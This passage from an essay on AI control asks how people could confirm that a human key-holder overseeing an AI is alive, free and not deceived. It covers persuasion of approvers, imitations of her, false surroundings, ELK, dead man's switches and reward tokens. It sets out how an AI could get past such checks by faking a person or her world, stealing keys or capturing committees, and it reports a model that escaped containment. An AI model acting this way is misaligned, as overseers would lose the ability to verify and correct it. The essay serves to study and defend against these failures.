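Requiring several holders to approve an action makes the AI less likely to get approval through persuasion. If it has a 30 per cent chance of persuading each of five holders, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of persuading all five is about 0.2 per cent. Otherwise, at least one holder refuses and can tell the others what the AI tried to do. If the rule requires only three of the five to approve, the AI's chance of success rises to about 16 per cent.

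The weak point is the assumption of independence, because a single story that reached all five holders could have close to a 30 per cent chance of persuading them all. Choosing holders with different backgrounds might help, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was clearly more persuasive than humans in 45 of the 49 social, political and psychological groups they examined. These are group averages, so they don't show whether individual holders would give in together. The AI could also try again with better arguments, and approach the most receptive holder first and let that person persuade the rest.

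Vermeer and Heitzenrater present this as a hypothesis, and the experiments so far support only parts of it. Even the best persuader in Hackenburg and colleagues' study left about half of its opponents unconvinced, which fits the claim that persuasion is uncertain. The evidence on detection is mixed, since users sensed a little of the covert chatbot's bias but participants could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false. Both studies used AI systems available in 2025 and 2026, so neither can show what a superintelligence would do.

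Detection would also depend on the method of persuasion. *Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions*, a forum post, describes two extremes. In the first, an AI builds trust, reports information selectively and later uses the trust to get around safeguards. In the second, it finds an input that bypasses a person's judgement altogether, something like an optical illusion for the mind. The first method is slow, which gives colleagues time to notice a change in the person, though each selective report may look harmless. The second is speculative, and requiring a second person's signature would protect against it only if the AI could not show the same input to both people.

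Vermeer and Heitzenrater's argument works best when the AI needs people to do something unusual, such as handing over a key or opening a locked door, because a holder may find such a request suspicious and refuse. To pass a survival check, the AI needs Duarte only to do what she does every month. As long as she believes nothing is wrong, it never has to ask her for anything. Adding four more holders would not change this, because they would also be sending their usual replies.

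## Simulated people and simulated surroundings

Premise 3 says that the response comes from the living holder, who sees the real world. After the AI has persuaded Duarte, she still sends her own replies and lives in the real world, where she might notice something that changes her mind. The premise could fail more completely in two ways. The AI could show the colleague an imitation of Duarte after her death, or it could keep her alive and show her a false world, so that she replies sincerely but is wrong about nearly everything. A good defence against an imitation may be useless against a false world, because the reply really is hers.

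### How well a model can imitate one person

To imitate Duarte, a model has to predict what she would say rather than what engineers her age usually say. Researchers call such a model a digital twin. Park, Zou and colleagues ran the best-known test, described in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), and have since repeated it with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants also completed surveys, a personality test and several games for real money, and did these again two weeks later.

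The team gave the model one person's interview transcript and survey answers, excluding the questions it would be asked, and told it to answer as that person. The results below cover 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes.

| Source of the guess | Share of the person's answers matched |
| --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
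| Model with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with the interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

People are inconsistent, so even the real Duarte would probably contradict about a fifth of her earlier answers. This makes opinions a poor test of identity. Even with a long list of Duarte's past answers, the colleague would need to ask roughly 400 questions to tell her apart from a model as good as the best one in the table 95 per cent of the time, assuming each answer is independent of the others.

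Even after the team deleted a random 80 per cent of each transcript, the interview-only version of the model matched 67.1 per cent of the answers.

The model did much worse at predicting what people do with money at stake. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions in the games missed people's real choices by 0.29 on average, slightly more than guessing the average choice for everybody would have (0.28). People's own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. The model predicted that people would pursue their own earnings more rationally than they did. A colleague who had seen Duarte make hard decisions would therefore have better evidence than her opinions.

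Studies differ on how personal such imitations are. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that twins built from rich personal data had an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.746 for twins built from demographic facts alone and 0.629 for random guesses. The difference between the two kinds of twin could easily be chance. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could fill in a personality questionnaire as a particular person would, and found that many stayed close to what they would have predicted for anybody. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

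Park and colleagues tested for this problem. When given only demographic facts, their model agreed with the person 61 per cent of the time and with a model that knew nothing about the person 75 per cent of the time. When given the interview and surveys, it agreed with the person 73 per cent of the time and with the uninformed model 64 per cent of the time. Richer data therefore made the imitation more specific to the person, at least for this model and these questions.

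Researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that a twin scoring 100 per cent on this measure matches people's answers as well as they match their own two weeks later. Park and colleagues' model with the interview and surveys scores about 92 per cent, and a model they trained on other participants' answers to the same questions scores about 95. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) gives 86 per cent for the earlier version of Park and colleagues' study, and about 88 per cent for twins built from another dataset with more than 500 answers per person. Those twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested.

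All these scores come from questionnaires and games. Fooling a friend is easier in some ways, because the AI can keep its messages short and choose when to write, but harder in others, because a friend remembers things that nobody recorded. *InterviewSim* (2026), which simulates real people from their public interviews, notes that the field lacks both data and tests for doing this at scale. This evidence doesn't show how long an imitation could fool someone who knew Duarte well, but the colleague shouldn't count on noticing it.

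### Forged proof of life and the family code word

Criminals already forge evidence that a person is alive, using much simpler methods. The FBI's *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims*, a public warning from December 2025, describes "virtual kidnapping", in which the criminals hold nobody. They take a person's photos from social media, alter them to look like proof of life, and send them to the family with a ransom demand. The fakes often contain mistakes, such as a missing scar or tattoo or the wrong body proportions. Some criminals send them in disappearing messages so that the family can't study them.

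An AI that had seen thousands of pictures of Duarte would not leave out a scar. Live video is little better evidence. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call in which the chief financial officer and the other colleagues were all fake. Adler and colleagues expected that people on a video call would soon be unable to tell whether they were seeing the real person, someone disguised as that person, or a complete simulation.

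The FBI advises families to agree on a code word that only they know. In the same year as the Arup fraud, a caller who sounded like Ferrari's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, phoned a manager at the company to discuss a secret deal. The manager asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

The question worked because the caller had copied Vigna's voice but didn't have his memories. Duarte shows her face and voice to everyone she meets, and each new recording helps a forger. A random code word that she has never used in public isn't in any of those recordings, so a forger who looks and sounds like her would still have to obtain the word. A book recommendation is weaker, since an AI that could read both men's messages could find the answer there.

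Anyone who hears a spoken code word can use it afterwards. That hardly matters to a family that needs the word once. For a monthly check over a network that the AI controls, the colleague would need a fresh challenge each time, as in the exchange with Duarte's signing key.

The code word also works against virtual kidnappers because they have no access to the person they claim to hold. Real kidnappers could demand it from their captive, and so could an AI that held Duarte. The FBI also advises families to try to reach the person before paying anything. According to the Seattle broadcaster KIRO 7, they can do this by calling a number they already know or asking other relatives. Duarte's colleague can't easily do this, because the AI runs the telephone network and could answer any number in the right voice.

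An AI that could imitate Duarte perfectly still couldn't sign a random number without her key. Imitation would help it more when something interrupts the routine. For example, the AI might appear on a video call as Duarte, tired and upset, and say that someone stole her laptop and she needs to register a new key. If her colleague accepts the key, all the AI's later replies will pass the check. The colleague could refuse any new key that Duarte doesn't hand over in person, but would then lose contact with the real Duarte if her laptop were stolen.

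### Credentials for being a person

Personhood credentials avoid the problem of forged faces by ignoring appearance. Adler and colleagues base them on the claim that AI can neither pass as a human offline nor break the best cryptography. An issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one credential after a check that involves the physical world at some point, for example through a passport. The holder can later show a website that they have a valid credential with a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing anything else. The website sees a pseudonym that works only there, and websites and issuers can't link it to the person's other pseudonyms even if they pool their records.

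Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues (2020), in *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, reviewed an older family of such systems, known as proof of personhood. Their designers want each person to have at most one identifier and no two people to share one, so that a network can hold fair votes or pay everyone a basic income. The systems typically require something that a human can easily do once but not twice and that an AI would find hard, such as being in a particular place at a particular time. The paper's measures of privacy include plausible deniability, meaning that people can convincingly deny owning a particular identity.

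These systems hide people's identities by design, so Duarte would have to register her credential with the colleague in person. The colleague would then see the same pseudonym every month and know that the same credential was in use, but her public key already provides that continuity. Neither the pseudonym nor the key shows who is using it. Adler and colleagues discuss people who sell or lend their credentials, and others who verify an account and then hand it to an AI. They also propose letting AI agents use a credential to show that they act for a real person, so a machine could write all of the messages without breaking any rule.

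Renewing a credential might still help. Adler and colleagues want credentials to expire or require regular checks, so that thieves can't use them forever. If Duarte had to renew hers at an office once a year, each renewal would be evidence that she was alive that day. But if she died a week later, the credential would remain valid for another 51 weeks. The clerk also might not know whether someone was waiting for her outside. An AI that controlled the office's computers could enter a renewal in the records itself, so it might not have to pass as a human. Adler and colleagues worry about the related danger that a dishonest issuer could create false credentials.

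### A living holder in a false world

Now suppose that Duarte answers every challenge herself, alone and unafraid, but the AI supplies her news, her readings from the power stations and the voices of the people she phones. When she orders a test shutdown, her screens show a shutdown whether or not one happened. The AI could do this without putting her in virtual reality, because anyone who oversees a national power grid learns about it almost entirely through machines.

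The AI could also pose as the colleague in letters to Duarte and as Duarte in letters to the colleague, while passing the random numbers and signatures between them unchanged, so every signature would be valid. If Duarte signed her letters too, the colleague would know that she wrote them, but she would have written them believing that all was well.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), turned the problem of false surroundings into a technical one, usually known as ELK. It describes an AI that guards a diamond in a building called the SmartVault. The AI predicts what the camera would show after each of many possible plans, then carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans stop a thief. Others replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video looks just as good. Choosing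 plans only by their predicted video therefore doesn't favor the ones that protect the diamond.

Christiano and colleagues think more cameras would help but don't want to rely on them, since a capable enough AI might fake the footage from all of them. They would rather ask the AI, because if it can predict exactly what a tampered camera will show, it must in some sense contain information about the tampering. They therefore imagine adding a "reporter", a component that reads the AI's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would train the reporter on simple cases in which they knew the right answer.

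But two very different reporters could pass this training. A direct translator reports what the AI's own model of the world contains. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and reports that. Their answers are identical whenever the person is right, so the training doesn't separate them. If the trainers make a mistake, the training favours the human simulator, because it copies the mistake. Later, when the AI fakes the video in a way no human could detect, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

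Christiano and colleagues apply the same reasoning to people. Humans might look safe on camera because an AI has kept them safe, but there are other explanations. The camera might be pointing at a film. The people might be machines built to look human, actors trained to seem happy, or the original people with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons. In each case someone has to work hard to make the result look normal. Christiano and colleagues don't expect an honest AI to explain technology humans can't understand, but they want it at least to reveal that the ordinary explanation is false.

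Duarte's monthly reply resembles the camera picture. Ordinarily, it would mean that a healthy, well-informed woman typed her passphrase, and the colleague wants to know whether that is what happened. Duarte faces the same problem with her control room.

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress on the problem within a year. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which invited outsiders to suggest solutions, described it as unsolved in the worst case. ARC's researchers could describe, for every training method they had thought of, a situation in which the AI would give plainly wrong answers despite having the information to answer correctly. They also said that such situations might never come up in practice.

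Later experiments tried weaker versions of the problem. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four sets of texts in which measurements are sometimes false. In one set, a short computer program puts a digital "diamond" in a "vault", and further code for a robber and a protector may remove it. Three measurements then check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its description includes the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber replaces the diamond with a rock that is just as hard, and the protector's code makes the vault always report the right shine and description, so all three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone.

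The detector learns from 5,000 simple programs, in which the measurements are always right, and 20,000 harder ones that are not labeled with the true outcome. In a tenth of the harder programs, all the measurements are positive even though the diamond is missing. Another dataset contains stories in which an AI must reach a profit target and sometimes plans to fool the auditor instead, for example with a forged bank website. Roger and colleagues' methods beat simple alternatives on most of the four datasets, but fell short of the best possible performance.

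In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) looked for unusual activity inside models that researchers had trained to behave differently in certain situations. Their detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think the approach may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes use will probably need better detectors and better ways to test them.

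Even a perfect reporter would help only people who could install it and trust its output. An AI developer might be able to do both before releasing a model. Duarte's colleague, who sees only messages that have crossed the AI's network, can't do either. The AI could forge a message saying that the reporter found no tampering.

### A protected home for a digital person

Paul Christiano also considered false surroundings from the victim's point of view, in a blog post titled *Secure homes for digital people*. A digital person, which does not yet exist, is someone whose mind runs as software, for example a detailed emulation of a human brain. Whoever owned the computer could copy such a person thousands of times and put the copies in horrible conditions, as happens to a scanned brain in *Lena*, a short story by qntm that Christiano mentions. He asked whether cryptography could give digital people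 control over what they experience and stop others from copying or rewinding them, even if an enemy owned the hardware.

The first part of the scheme is a virtual home where the digital person controls every detail of the surroundings, decides whether and how to hear messages from outside, and can pause for as long as they like. They have their own private storage and computers, so they can check signatures and hold encrypted conversations. They can visit virtual worlds that others control and always return home.

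To protect the home, Christiano would scramble the person and the home together with indistinguishability obfuscation, which hides how a program works without changing its behavior. Formally, the method guarantees only that if two programs of equal length always produce the same outputs, nobody can tell which one a scrambled version came from. The person would then hand out the scrambled version and try to destroy every unprotected copy.

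A person keeps changing, so the scheme has to protect a program that runs for years. Christiano writes one step of a digital person's life as

(S[t+1], output[t]) = C(S[t], input[t])

where S[t] is the state of the person and home at step t, and C is the program that advances it. The owner of the hardware stores the state only in encrypted and signed form. At each step, a scrambled controller with a hidden key checks the signature, decrypts the state, applies C, and encrypts and signs the result. If the owner alters the stored state, the signature no longer matches and the controller refuses to run it. According to Christiano, a hostile owner can then do only three things: run several copies, return to an old saved state, or stop the person early.

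Christiano estimates that obfuscation with today's methods would slow a program by a factor closer to 10 billion than to 10. At a factor of 10 billion, one second of the person's life would take more than 300 years to run. Christiano would therefore obfuscate only a small controller and protect the rest with faster methods. One is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, and which Christiano guesses might eventually slow the program by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Another is to have an untrusted computer do most of the work and prove that it did so correctly. Christiano would not be surprised if the total slowdown eventually fell to a factor of 2, but also finds 10 or 10,000 plausible. He expects that some digital people will eventually be able to afford the protection and that most will never have it.

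The home could also fail if somebody broke the cryptography, if an attacker sent it trillions of malicious messages in search of a single software bug, or if the person inside were persuaded to hand over their own code.

### Rewinding and the single timeline

Persuasion becomes far more dangerous when the attacker can save a person's state, try an argument, and restore the saved state if it fails. The person then faces the next argument with no memory of the last. Christiano imagines a billion attempts. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of success, about a thousand would succeed, and the attacker needs only one. The attacker could also learn a secret in one conversation and use it in another, where the person would have no memory of revealing it.

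Unlike an ordinary overseer, a rewound person can't warn anyone about a failed attempt.

The home alone doesn't prevent this, because each attempt is a valid run of the program. Christiano says that nothing can stop an attacker from making many valid runs on ordinary computers. The second part of the scheme therefore depends on a small piece of tamper-resistant hardware outside the home, which contains a secret key and a counter. The hardware signs each new input together with the current count, then raises the count by one. The controller accepts an input only if its count matches the person's own step number.

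Suppose the person has reached step 41 and the attacker sends "trust me". The hardware signs the message with the number 41 and moves on to 42. The person refuses, so the attacker restores the saved state from step 41 and tries "your friend sent me". The hardware signs this message with the number 42, but the restored person is at step 41, so the controller rejects it. The attacker can replay "trust me", since its signature is still valid, but will get the same answer. The person therefore has a single timeline, though they can deliberately set up a copy tied to a different piece of hardware.

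A trusted outside party could do the same job by approving every input. As Christiano puts it, "The real critical ingredient is me trusting someone on the outside."

Christiano also describes a version with simpler devices, each of which holds two secrets and will reveal either one but never both. Before each step, the attacker must name the 100 new devices for the following step. The controller hashes that list together with the next input to get 100 bits. Each bit determines which secret the attacker must extract from one of the current devices. A different input gives a different string of bits, so at least one device would have to reveal its second secret, which it can't do.

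A third version would replace the trusted devices with a small quantum computer, because an unknown quantum state cannot be copied. Christiano thinks this idea has at least an 85 per cent chance of working but says an expert needs to analyse it further. It would protect a person only once it was set up, and it would fail if the attacker had a quantum computer powerful enough to run the whole home.

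### Objections to the scheme

One reader replied that an attacker might not need to rewind anybody, because the attacker could record what goes into the home and what comes out, train a model to imitate the person, and practise on the model. This may take surprisingly few recordings, because future models will already contain a great deal of information about people in general. Park and colleagues' result with a fifth of each interview supports this, at least for opinions. The reader suggested passing everything the person said through software that removed traces of their personality, but conceded that this would make it hard for the person to form lasting friendships.

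Another reader pointed out that the scheme doesn't stop the hardware's owner from deleting the person or pausing them forever. The protection against rewinding even makes deletion worse. Restoring last year's backup counts as rewinding, so the controller will accept only the inputs that the hardware signed after the backup, in their original order. If those inputs are lost, nobody can revive the person with new experiences.

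Defenders of the scheme answered that an attacker who can't copy or torment a digital person has little reason to run them, and that not being run might be better than slavery. This is a reasonable answer to Christiano's problem of how to prevent abuse, but it doesn't help with a survival check, which is meant to show that the person still exists.

Readers also asked whether someone who had retreated home would effectively be in solitary confinement, since the attacker controls the line to the outside. Friends could prove their identity with keys kept inside their own homes, but the attacker could still cut off contact. One reader proposed that digital people consult a public timestamped record to detect whether someone had rewound them. A malicious owner could show them an old copy of the record, though extending it convincingly would take a lot of computing power.

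### Why the scheme doesn't protect biological people

Duarte has no code to scramble, and her brain reacts to whatever reaches her eyes and ears, with no controller to check a signature first. She can't encrypt her memories or pause herself when she distrusts her surroundings. She could lock herself in a house with her own computers, but the AI's factories might have made them, and she would still need food.

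On the other hand, Duarte already has the single timeline that Christiano's scheme needs elaborate measures to provide. Nobody knows how to copy a living brain or return it to an earlier state, so if an AI tries to persuade her and fails, she will remember the attempt. Some sedatives temporarily prevent people from forming new memories, which would let a captor repeat a conversation, but this falls far short of resetting her brain exactly a billion times.

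The main objections to the scheme also apply to her. The AI could kill her, and cryptography would not prevent it. It could also train a model on decades of her messages and test its arguments on that model before trying the best one on her. Present models would be more useful for predicting her opinions than whether she would give in when something important was at stake.

If someone managed to emulate Duarte's entire brain, the copy would presumably remember her passphrase, unlike a model trained on her letters. It could answer the colleague's challenges after her death without the AI reading the passphrase from her brain or stealing it from a keyboard. Philosophers disagree about whether such a copy would still be Duarte. Even if it were, whoever owned the hardware could keep resetting it to an earlier state until it gave the reply they wanted.

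## Commitments, heartbeats and dead man's switches

Premise 4 is that the response is fresh and follows rules fixed beforehand. Both conditions depend on timing, which cryptography is good at establishing. A published hash can show that data existed by a certain time, and a random number included in a reply can show that the reply didn't exist before the number was generated. Premise 5 requires someone to act when the signal is missing or wrong. Cryptography can carry out only a few kinds of action, such as releasing or destroying a file.

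### What a commitment proves

In 1610 Galileo wanted credit for a discovery about Saturn before he was ready to announce it, so he sent other astronomers a string of 37 jumbled letters. In the right order, they formed a Latin sentence saying that he had seen the highest planet as three bodies. The letters showed that he had settled on his sentence by that summer, but they were not binding, because they could also be arranged into other sentences. Johannes Kepler, for example, rearranged them into an announcement that Mars had two moons.

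A hash commitment is binding, which makes it useless as a sign of life. If Duarte publishes one today, nothing that happens to her in the next ten years can change the value inside, so the value can't show whether she is still alive. Someone eventually has to open the commitment, but that could be a thief who stole the value from her.

A commitment to m also doesn't show that m was the only value its author committed to. An analyst could publish a separate commitment to each possible election result, open the correct one afterwards, and never mention the rest.

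Leslie Lamport described a login method in 1981 that turns one secret into a long series of commitments. Duarte would pick a random number and hash it 120 times, each time hashing the previous result. She would give the colleague the last value. Each month she would send the value just before the one the colleague already had, and the colleague would hash it once and check that the result matched. Someone who had seen every value so far still couldn't find the next one without reversing the hash. But the starting number determines all ten years of monthly replies from the first day, so a thief who copied it once could send every reply on time.

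Commitments are more useful for the second half of premise 4, the fixed rules. The colleague could publish a rule that a reply more than a day late counts as a failure whatever the excuse, or that Duarte can register a new key only in person. If part of the rule has to stay secret, such as the meaning of a duress signal, the colleague can publish a hash of that part and reveal the text later. Outsiders could then check whether the colleague had changed the rule to fit a strange reply, but they couldn't make the colleague follow it. In 1942, for example, SOE staff ignored a clear rule about security checks.

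### Why a fresh reply needs an unpredictable number

If the colleague sent Duarte the date each month instead of a random number, someone who borrowed her signing device for an afternoon could sign the next fifty years of monthly dates in advance. That would take only 600 signatures and would work even if the device never revealed its key.

A short random number is not much better. With 20 bits there are about a million possible challenges, and a device that makes 10,000 signatures a second could answer all of them in under two minutes. With 128 bits there would be too many answers to compute or store.

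The number must also be recent. If the colleague picked it in January, a correct reply in June shows only that someone computed the reply after January.

Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, gave a public proof of life of this kind. In October 2016 WikiLeaks posted three hashes as commitments to unreleased files, at about the time Ecuador cut off his internet access in its London embassy. Some followers mistook the hashes for the output of a dead man's switch and concluded that he was dead. In a live video the following January, Assange read out the number of a recent block in Bitcoin's ledger and digits from its hash. Nobody could have known those digits much earlier, so the video could not be an old recording.

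This was good evidence that he was alive, but no evidence that he was free. He had not left the building since 2012 because he expected to be arrested. Today a fake video made in real time could also show him reading out the digits.

### Dating records before superintelligence

Including a recent random number in a message shows that the message was completed after the number was generated. Publishing the message's hash shows that the message existed by the time of publication. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta described a digital version of this second check in 1991, and in 1995 their company began printing a weekly hash among the small advertisements in The New York Times. A forger would have to alter every surviving copy of the newspaper to backdate a document.

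The forum post *timestamping through the Singularity* applies the method to the fear that a future AI might rewrite so many records that nobody could tell which were real. It relies on Bitcoin's ledger, a chain of blocks in which each block contains the hash of the one before. Computers compete to add the next block by searching for a number that makes the block's hash begin with a long run of zeros. Anyone who changed an old block would have to repeat the search for every later block while everyone else kept extending the chain.

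Space in the ledger cost about two cents a byte when the post appeared, so a free service called OpenTimestamps combines many hashes into one. It hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains, and records that hash in the ledger. To prove that a document was included, its owner needs only the partner hash at each level. About 90,000 hashes were pending at the time, and 17 partner hashes are enough for a group of that size.

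The writer used the service to date lists of file hashes covering about 90 million scientific articles and 7 million books. The dates will be useful later only if people preserve the lists, the timestamp proofs and at least part of the archive. The hash functions must also remain mostly unbroken, and someone must keep extending the ledger with up-to-date machines. The writer worries that Bitcoin could switch to a new hash function but old timestamps could not. In 1993, Haber, Stornetta and Dave Bayer had already proposed timestamping the document and its old proof again with a stronger function before the old one fails.

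One commenter objected that an AI able to rewrite all physical evidence could also out-compute everyone else on the ledger, or replace every copy of it. Another replied that a false history would still need as much computing work as the real one. That requirement protects the ledger only if the AI cannot easily outdo decades of human computing, which is doubtful once it runs the chip factories.

A third commenter thought the AI wouldn't attack the ledger at all. If people in the future opened the archive and found that every book treated pink unicorns as ordinary animals, they would probably call it a hoax before they doubted their own memories. The AI might therefore find it easier to persuade people that a true record is false than to change the record, much as the Germans discredited Dourlein and Ubbink before they reached London.

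A timestamp would be most useful to Duarte's colleague for protecting her public key. If the colleague timestamps the key on a public ledger in 2026, an AI that replaces it in 2031 can't easily give the replacement a 2026 date. But the timestamp shows only that the key existed in 2026, not whose it was, and an AI that planned ahead could have timestamped its own key the same week.

### When a heartbeat stops

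Heartbeats need fresh numbers too. If the note Duarte sends every Monday contains nothing unpredictable, she could have signed a year of notes in advance, and they would keep arriving after her death. Including the hash of a Bitcoin block mined that morning would prevent this.

When a note fails to arrive, the colleague can't tell whether the sender is dead or the network is slow. Engineers who build systems out of many computers have the same problem, because a crashed machine looks the same from outside as one with a very slow connection. They set a time limit and treat any machine that misses it as dead. A longer limit causes fewer false alarms but gives the adversary more time.

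Suppose Duarte sends a heartbeat every month and, while free, misses 1 per cent of her deadlines through illness or bad connections. The colleague will then get at least one false alarm in about 11 per cent of years. Waiting for two misses in a row cuts this to about 0.1 per cent, if the misses are independent, but it also gives the adversary another month.

### A formal dead man's switch

A dead man's switch responds to silence without anyone having to decide what to do. Hackaday (2026) compares the switches that some whistleblowers and journalists set up to the Cold War threat of automatic nuclear retaliation. If the person stops checking in, the switch releases damaging information, so an enemy who knows this has a reason to leave the person alone.

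Google has offered a mild version of a dead man's switch since 2013. A user chooses a period of inactivity, from three to eighteen months, after which Google shares data with chosen contacts, deletes the account, or both. The user has to trust Google to keep the data private until then and to follow the instructions when the time comes.

Banerjee, Bozhko and colleagues (2026), in *Dead Man's Switch Cryptography*, set out to do this without relying on a single trusted party. They describe their work as the first formal study of the problem, which they define as controlling what happens to a long-lived secret when its only keeper dies. In release mode, only the keeper's nominees receive the secret, and in delete mode, the protocol destroys it.

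Their starting point is secret sharing, but over thirty years a thief might steal enough shares, one at a time, to rebuild the secret. Proactive secret sharing prevents this by regularly changing all the shares without changing the secret. In the earlier example, the secret was 7 and the shares 11, 15 and 19 came from the line y = 7 + 4x. To refresh them, the group picks a random line that passes through zero, say y = 3x, and adds its heights, 3, 6 and 9, to the shares. The new shares are 14, 21 and 28, and their line still crosses x = 0 at 7. A thief who stole the first person's old share and the second person's new one would have 11 and 21, and the line through those points crosses x = 0 at 1 instead of 7.

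The group itself can also change. In 2020, Fabrice Benhamouda and colleagues designed a system in which each committee passes new shares to a newly chosen committee and then erases its own. Nobody knows who is on a committee until its members have done their work, so an attacker doesn't know whom to bribe or hack. Later researchers named this style of protocol YOSO, for "you only speak once". Banerjee and colleagues extend the 2020 design so that the dealer, the person who first shares out the secret, keeps control of the process.

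Deletion follows directly from this extended design, but release needs more tools. A public-key infrastructure, a trusted directory that links people to their public keys, helps identify the right nominees. One kind of encryption locks the secret for several nominees at once. Another opens correctly under only one key, which makes it hard to prepare a package that two nominees would open to different contents. Participants use zero-knowledge proofs to show that they have followed the rules.

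Banerjee and colleagues define security in the universal composability framework, which Ran Canetti introduced in 2001. The framework compares a real protocol with an imaginary one in which everybody hands their data to an honest trustee. For a dead man's switch, the trustee would guard the secret while its owner is active, then either give it to the nominees or destroy it. The real protocol is secure if every attack on it has a matching attack on the imaginary one, so that an observer who chooses everyone's inputs and sees the results can't tell which of the two is running. An attacker can do very little against the honest trustee, and so can do no more against a secure protocol. The guarantee still holds when the protocol runs alongside many others.

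Banerjee and colleagues prove that both modes meet this definition under standard assumptions. The proof covers what happens to the secret after the protocol receives its messages or fails to receive them. Even a perfect executor can act only on the messages it receives, so if the AI has Duarte's key and keeps sending signals in her place, the executor will wait forever, and so will the real protocol.

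### Which assumptions a superintelligence would strain

The arithmetic of secret sharing would hold up best, because its secrecy is information-theoretic, while the encryption and the proofs depend on hardness assumptions.

The assumption about honest share-holders looks much weaker. The 2020 system tolerates an attacker who controls about a quarter of the participants at any time. Suppose each committee has 100 members, chosen at random, and any 50 shares rebuild the secret. An AI that controlled a quarter of the possible members would get at least 50 seats on about one committee in 15 million. If it controlled 60 per cent, it would get them on about 98 per cent of committees. With 50 seats it could read the secret early, and with 51 it could withhold enough shares to prevent a release. The participants are computers as well as people, so an AI that runs most of a country's machines might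 start with a majority.

An AI that ran the key directory could list its own key under a nominee's name. If it ran the network, it could delay heartbeats or work out from the traffic who was on each committee. Deletion depends on members erasing their shares, and nobody can check remotely that a computer has kept no copy. In release mode, the nominees must also be alive and free to use what they receive, so the question of whether Duarte is alive and free applies to them too.

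A dead man's switch can also give the adversary the wrong incentive. If the AI feared the release, it would want Duarte's heartbeats to continue, and Duarte could still send them in captivity. In 2013, journalists reported that Edward Snowden had arranged for his documents to come out if anything happened to him. The security expert Bruce Schneier pointed out that this would instead give anyone who wanted the documents published a reason to kill Snowden.

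### Paying an AI with secrets

Carl Shulman, a researcher on advanced AI, suggested using secrets to give the AI a reason to cooperate. *A path to AI* (Dronic, 2017) quotes Bostrom's account, in which the AI "places final value on receiving a stream" of cryptographic reward tokens. Each token is the key to a cipher that people created before the AI and built into its goals. The AI can test a token on the cipher but cannot guess one. People hand over the tokens at a steady rate as long as the AI behaves.

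The summary in *Superintelligence 13* explains that this is meant to prevent wireheading, in which an AI rewards itself by tampering with whatever delivers the reward. An AI that wanted a high number in its own memory could change the number, but it can't give itself a key it has never seen.

The AI could, however, take the key from the people who have it. Bostrom proposed storing the tokens where guards could destroy them at the first sign of an attempt to take them. That might deter a clumsy attempt, but it would also give the AI a good reason to wait until it could take all the tokens at once or deceive the guards.

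The same summary mentions making the AI discount future rewards heavily, so that long-term plans are not worth the risk of detection. This does little to prevent fast plans. Suppose a token loses 10 per cent of its value to the AI for each day it has to wait. One token a day forever is worth 10 tokens today. If the vault holds 1,000 tokens, a theft that takes 60 days is worth fewer than 2, so the AI has no reason to plan one. But a theft that takes an hour is worth nearly the full 1,000, and the AI would attempt it if it had more than a 1 per cent chance of success.

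Dronic proposed a variant in which the tokens unlock data about people's lives, which the AI needs to learn. The AI could rent the keys from their owners, seize them, or break the encryption. Dronic wanted more people to keep their keys offline as AI advanced, some of them on paper, and wanted the network to return to an earlier, safe version if the AI attacked. Keeping a key on paper protects it from hackers, but its owner could still be attacked.

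If Duarte held the tokens, the AI would care about her only as a source of them, and not about whether she handed them over freely or under threat. The idea also assumes that developers can write a chosen goal into an AI, but today's models acquire their goals in training, which developers can't control that precisely.

Forum moderators rejected the post proposing a switch triggered by human extinction, and one of them asked how anyone would program an AI to recognise reliably that the switch had gone off.

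### What could follow an alarm

Premise 5 can fail even when somebody notices the alarm. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model got out of a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's security upgrades after an earlier incident had proved insufficient.

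OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November, describes a central system that tracks the jobs the company's research models are running and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives more detail. To stop a job, a monitor sends the job's number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't. Stored copies of earlier permissions cause the delay of up to 35 seconds, which OpenAI hopes to eliminate.

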